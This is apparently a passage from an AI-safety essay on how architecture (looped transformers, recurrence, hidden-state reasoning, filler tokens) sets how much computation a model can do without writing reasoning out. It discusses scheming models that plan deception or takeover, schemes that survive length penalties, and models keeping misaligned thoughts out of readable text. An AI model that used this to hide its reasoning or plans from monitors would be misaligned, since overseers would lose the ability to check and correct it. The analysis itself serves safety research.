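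Some of Kimi-K3's attention layers update a running memory from one token to the next. A circuit can compute the result of these updates in parallel with a moderate increase in depth, even though they look like a long sequential chain. Redwood considers the extra depth somewhat concerning, though less so than if the developers had reached it by stacking more layers.

### Designs that reason without writing

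Depth grows much faster when information can pass from token to token without being written out as text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare how depth grows in several designs with the number of layers L, the width D and the text length T. The example figures below leave out constant factors and assume 60 layers, a width of 4,096, a text of 131,072 tokens and, for the last design, 10,000 steps of reasoning.

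| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes readable tokens | L × (log T + log D) | 1,740 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 1.6 million |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden states | L × steps × (log T + log D) | 17.4 million |

In a recurrent network, each position passes a hidden state to the next, so the longest serial path runs through the whole text. Meta's COCONUT uses the hidden-state design, which feeds the activations from the end of one pass back into the first layer of the next. If a model also keeps unreadable memories between conversations, Brown-Cohen and colleagues can give no limit on its serial depth in terms of its size, because each memory may build on earlier ones.

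A speed prior penalizes written and hidden reasoning about equally when they take the same number of steps. With 10,000 steps of either kind, the model runs 10,000 passes one after another, so the total computation and overall serial depth are about the same. The two kinds of reasoning differ in how often the chain passes through text and in how much information each step can carry. Gemma 3 1B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a token carries at most 18 bits. Its internal state at one position has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits, as much as 1,024 tokens.

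A design can run recurrently without being deep. Mamba, a language model that updates a hidden state at each token, has a mathematically equivalent parallel form. A circuit can combine the updates in a tree, just as it can combine the moves of a token on a row of cells. Redwood's paper therefore gives Mamba a depth only moderately above a transformer's.

In a looped transformer, three loops triple both the depth and the computation of each forward pass compared with one loop, without adding weights. If the model still works well with more loops, the developer can change the number after training, so the design no longer fixes the maximum depth of a pass.

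Looping can add much more serial depth than the number of loops per token. Transformers cache intermediate results for earlier tokens so that later tokens can look them up. Maarten Baert explains in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026) that depth can build up across tokens if loops share this cache. Suppose a model makes ten passes per token but can store the results of only five. The sixth pass overwrites the result of the first, so the next token's first pass reads what the previous token computed in its sixth. Each token can therefore extend the chain by about five passes, and 1,000 tokens can produce a chain of about 5,000 passes that never goes through text.

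The question became practical when the technology news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that none of the company's current frontier models, Astra included, has a computation graph more than about twice as deep as GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, which recounts the exchange, treats this as reassuring about Astra and places most of the risk in later models with more loops. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Redwood's paper, objected that OpenAI might have chosen a low number of loops that it can easily raise. Baert adds that Pachocki didn't say whether he meant the depth per token or over a whole answer. A commenter replied that OpenAI had also indicated that the model has no recurrence, so shared caches would make the company's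 statements almost dishonest.

### Extra tokens that carry no reasoning

Even meaningless text can give a model more computation. Suppose a prompt ends with 1,000 dots. The model processes every dot with all its layers, and the position that produces the answer can use what the other positions have computed. For Gemma 3 27B, each extra token takes at least 54 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight, so 1,000 dots add at least 54 trillion. If the dots double the length of the text, they add only 20 levels to a serial depth of over 11,000.

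Dots that the model writes itself work almost the same way. The passes run one after another, but a dot that was certain to come next carries no information from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next. Repeating a question also adds positions, and it lets every word of the second copy use the whole question. The early words of the first copy can't do this because each position has access only to the text before it.

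These extra positions help when a task needs many independent operations. To find out whether any two of 50 numbers add up to 100, a model has to check 1,225 pairs, and it can spread those checks across the dots. A long chain of dependent steps doesn't benefit directly, but it can benefit if there is a parallel shortcut that the network otherwise had no room for. For example, padding symbols let a shallow transformer recognize nested brackets.

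Baert ran an informal experiment on this with GPT-6 Astra and other OpenAI models. The models read long lists of simple variable assignments, such as subtracting one variable from another, and had to give the final value of one variable without any written reasoning. After each assignment, the prompt contained a short placeholder where the new value would go, which gave the model extra positions but no answers. He checked that the models had used no reasoning tokens. The list length at which Astra solved half the problems was about four times that for GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that for GPT-4.

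The number of assignments overstates how much depth these problems need. Baert's published example has 20 assignments, but only 11 affect the answer, and the longest chain among those has eight steps. The other nine change variables that later lines overwrite or never use. Baert also noticed that Astra could sometimes guess the result of a long calculation on a single variable from its statistical properties, so he made two more versions, one using only swaps and the other only addition, subtraction and bitwise exclusive or. On these, Astra's lead fell to about a factor of three.

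Even these versions may not require sequential computation. Swaps are rearrangements, which language models can learn to combine by doubling, and a similar shortcut works for a variable with only a few possible values. The results show that Astra does much more than its predecessors without writing out intermediate steps, but greater depth, better shortcuts and better guesses could each explain part of the improvement.

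### Tasks that extra parallel computation can't solve

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) proposes that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and simulating physical systems, requires more sequential computation and can't come from parallel computation alone. The paper compares many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard one. The total work may be the same, but several people could fill in the easy puzzles at once, while each blank in the hard one depends on others.

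Their definition uses circuits whose gates can take a majority vote among many inputs. A problem counts as parallel if such circuits can solve it with a size polynomial in the input length and a depth that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of that length. Otherwise it is inherently serial. Like the result on planning with chance, the hypothesis relies on the unproven belief that some problems in P are inherently serial.

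Liu, Preechakul and colleagues use the example of Rule 110, which updates a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A table of eight entries gives a cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbors. They say that finding a cell's value in row N requires simulating each row in turn. That is slightly too strong, because a circuit can skip rows by using a larger table. A cell's value four rows later depends on nine cells, which have 512 possible patterns, so a 60-layer transformer with a table of that size in each layer could cover 240 rows instead of 60. Covering eight rows per layer would take a table of 131,072 patterns. The table grows so fast that adding width soon stops being a practical substitute for depth.

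Neither a fixed-depth transformer nor Mamba can solve such problems at every length in one pass. Recurrent networks can, as can models that repeat layers as often as necessary and transformers that write out their reasoning. But running many steps in sequence isn't enough by itself. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues prove that a diffusion model, which produces its output by refining noise step by step, remains equivalent to a constant-depth circuit even with infinitely many steps if its network has constant depth.

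They acknowledge that the theory concerns the hardest cases. Most instances in practice may allow a parallel solution, and an approximate answer may be good enough. An AI system planning a deception presumably needs only a plan that works, so the hypothesis doesn't show that it would need a long chain of steps.

### Penalizing written reasoning

Each token that Gemma 3 27B writes adds at least 54 billion operations and up to about 11,700 levels of depth. A penalty on token count therefore penalizes both total computation and serial depth, in a nearly fixed ratio. It can't favor a wide solution over a deep one unless the model does some of the work in the positions and layers of forward passes it would run anyway.

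A steep penalty may reduce the quality of reasoning as well as its length. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues read recent results on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, as evidence that language models contain both shallow rules of thumb and slower, more general methods. A model with too small a reasoning budget falls back on the rules of thumb and becomes less reliable on unfamiliar problems. The fast solution can generalize badly, as with the unrolled loops that a strong speed prior favors.

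*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that a mild penalty would do little against deception anyway. Its example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to write long reasoning through reinforcement learning, with no pressure to make that reasoning look harmless. Carlsmith's argument that scheming wastes about 0.1% of a model's computation assumed a network that answers in one pass. The essay tentatively suggests that speed costs don't matter for models like R1-Zero, because R1-Zero's training left a lot of slack and explored few alternatives.

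The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score better than the others. As an invented example, suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, every 1,000 tokens lower the score by 0.01, and the model starts each answer with 50 tokens about why it should play along for now. Those tokens lower the score by 0.0005. If all the sampled answers include them, the penalty is the same for each answer and drops out of the comparison, so training doesn't discourage them. Even if one answer leaves them out, differences of thousands of tokens in the rest of the reasoning will usually hide the 50-token difference. The problem gets worse as tasks need longer reasoning, because a fixed amount of scheming becomes a smaller share of the total.

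As a test, the author proposes taking a model that already writes a short section of scheming before it solves each problem, then training it with a mild length penalty and about as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero received. The author gives a 75% probability that the scheming would survive. This prediction applies only to a model that already schemes, not to how likely training is to produce one. A length penalty could in principle make that less likely, even if it can't remove the scheming afterward.

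The essay gives other reasons why R1-Zero doesn't scheme, and one of them depends indirectly on speed. A model uses the same weights for direct answers, short reasoning and long reasoning. Direct answers leave little room for scheming, so if training makes them honest, some of that honesty should carry over to longer reasoning. The author predicts, with 80% confidence, that teaching a model to be nice without written reasoning but to scheme with it would take at least 1.5 times as many examples as teaching it only to scheme when it reasons in writing. If so, limiting serial computation in one setting would also help prevent scheming in settings without that limit.

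The other main reason is that most of what these models know comes from human text, in which people rarely solve mathematics problems as part of a secret plan. These and smaller considerations lowered the author's estimate, from about 25% to 15%, of the chance that the first AI systems able to speed up safety research tenfold will be schemers. A commenter objected that one OpenAI model reasoned at length about how its trainers would score it, and that its writing became less legible during training. The author replied that these examples came from environments designed to tempt the model into breaking rules, and agreed to limit the claim to ordinary training.

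### Where the depth limit affects a schemer

A model can draw far fewer successive conclusions in a forward pass than its depth in levels suggests. Gemma 3 1B has 1,954 levels by Redwood's measure, but only 26 layers. Each layer accounts for about 75 levels, most of which only add up numbers. If every step of an argument needs the result of an earlier layer, the model can take at most 26 steps. A schemer that took ten steps to decide to play along would use more than a third of them, or a sixth in a model with 60 layers. This would put it at a real disadvantage if it rederived its plan before a task that needs every layer.

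Researchers disagree about whether this limit is tight enough to matter. Redwood's paper lists several tasks that seem to need a lot of serial reasoning, which a model of limited depth would have to write down, and one of them is performing well in training to gain power later. This is more plausible for planning a takeover than for deciding to behave well, which takes only a short plan. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Geoffrey Irving asked experts on circuit complexity, who told him that a bound on depth has to be very low to provide much assurance.

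The same essay's author worked on a study of how long a task models can complete without written reasoning. Among the study's open models, having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with completing tasks twice as long, though the author has little confidence in the exact figure. If it is roughly right, a modest increase in depth could let a model do considerably more hidden planning. Extra loops may help less than extra layers, because loops reuse the same weights.

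The limit disappears almost entirely once a model can write out its reasoning. A plan that would take up a sixth of a 60-layer network fits into a few sentences, which add little to the thousands of tokens a model may write for a hard problem. The main obstacle to scheming in text is that someone might read it. Redwood warns in its paper that current models already have fairly strong control over what they write, and that training often puts some pressure on them to keep misaligned thoughts out of their written reasoning. The more serial computation a model can do between tokens, the more of those thoughts it can move out of the text.
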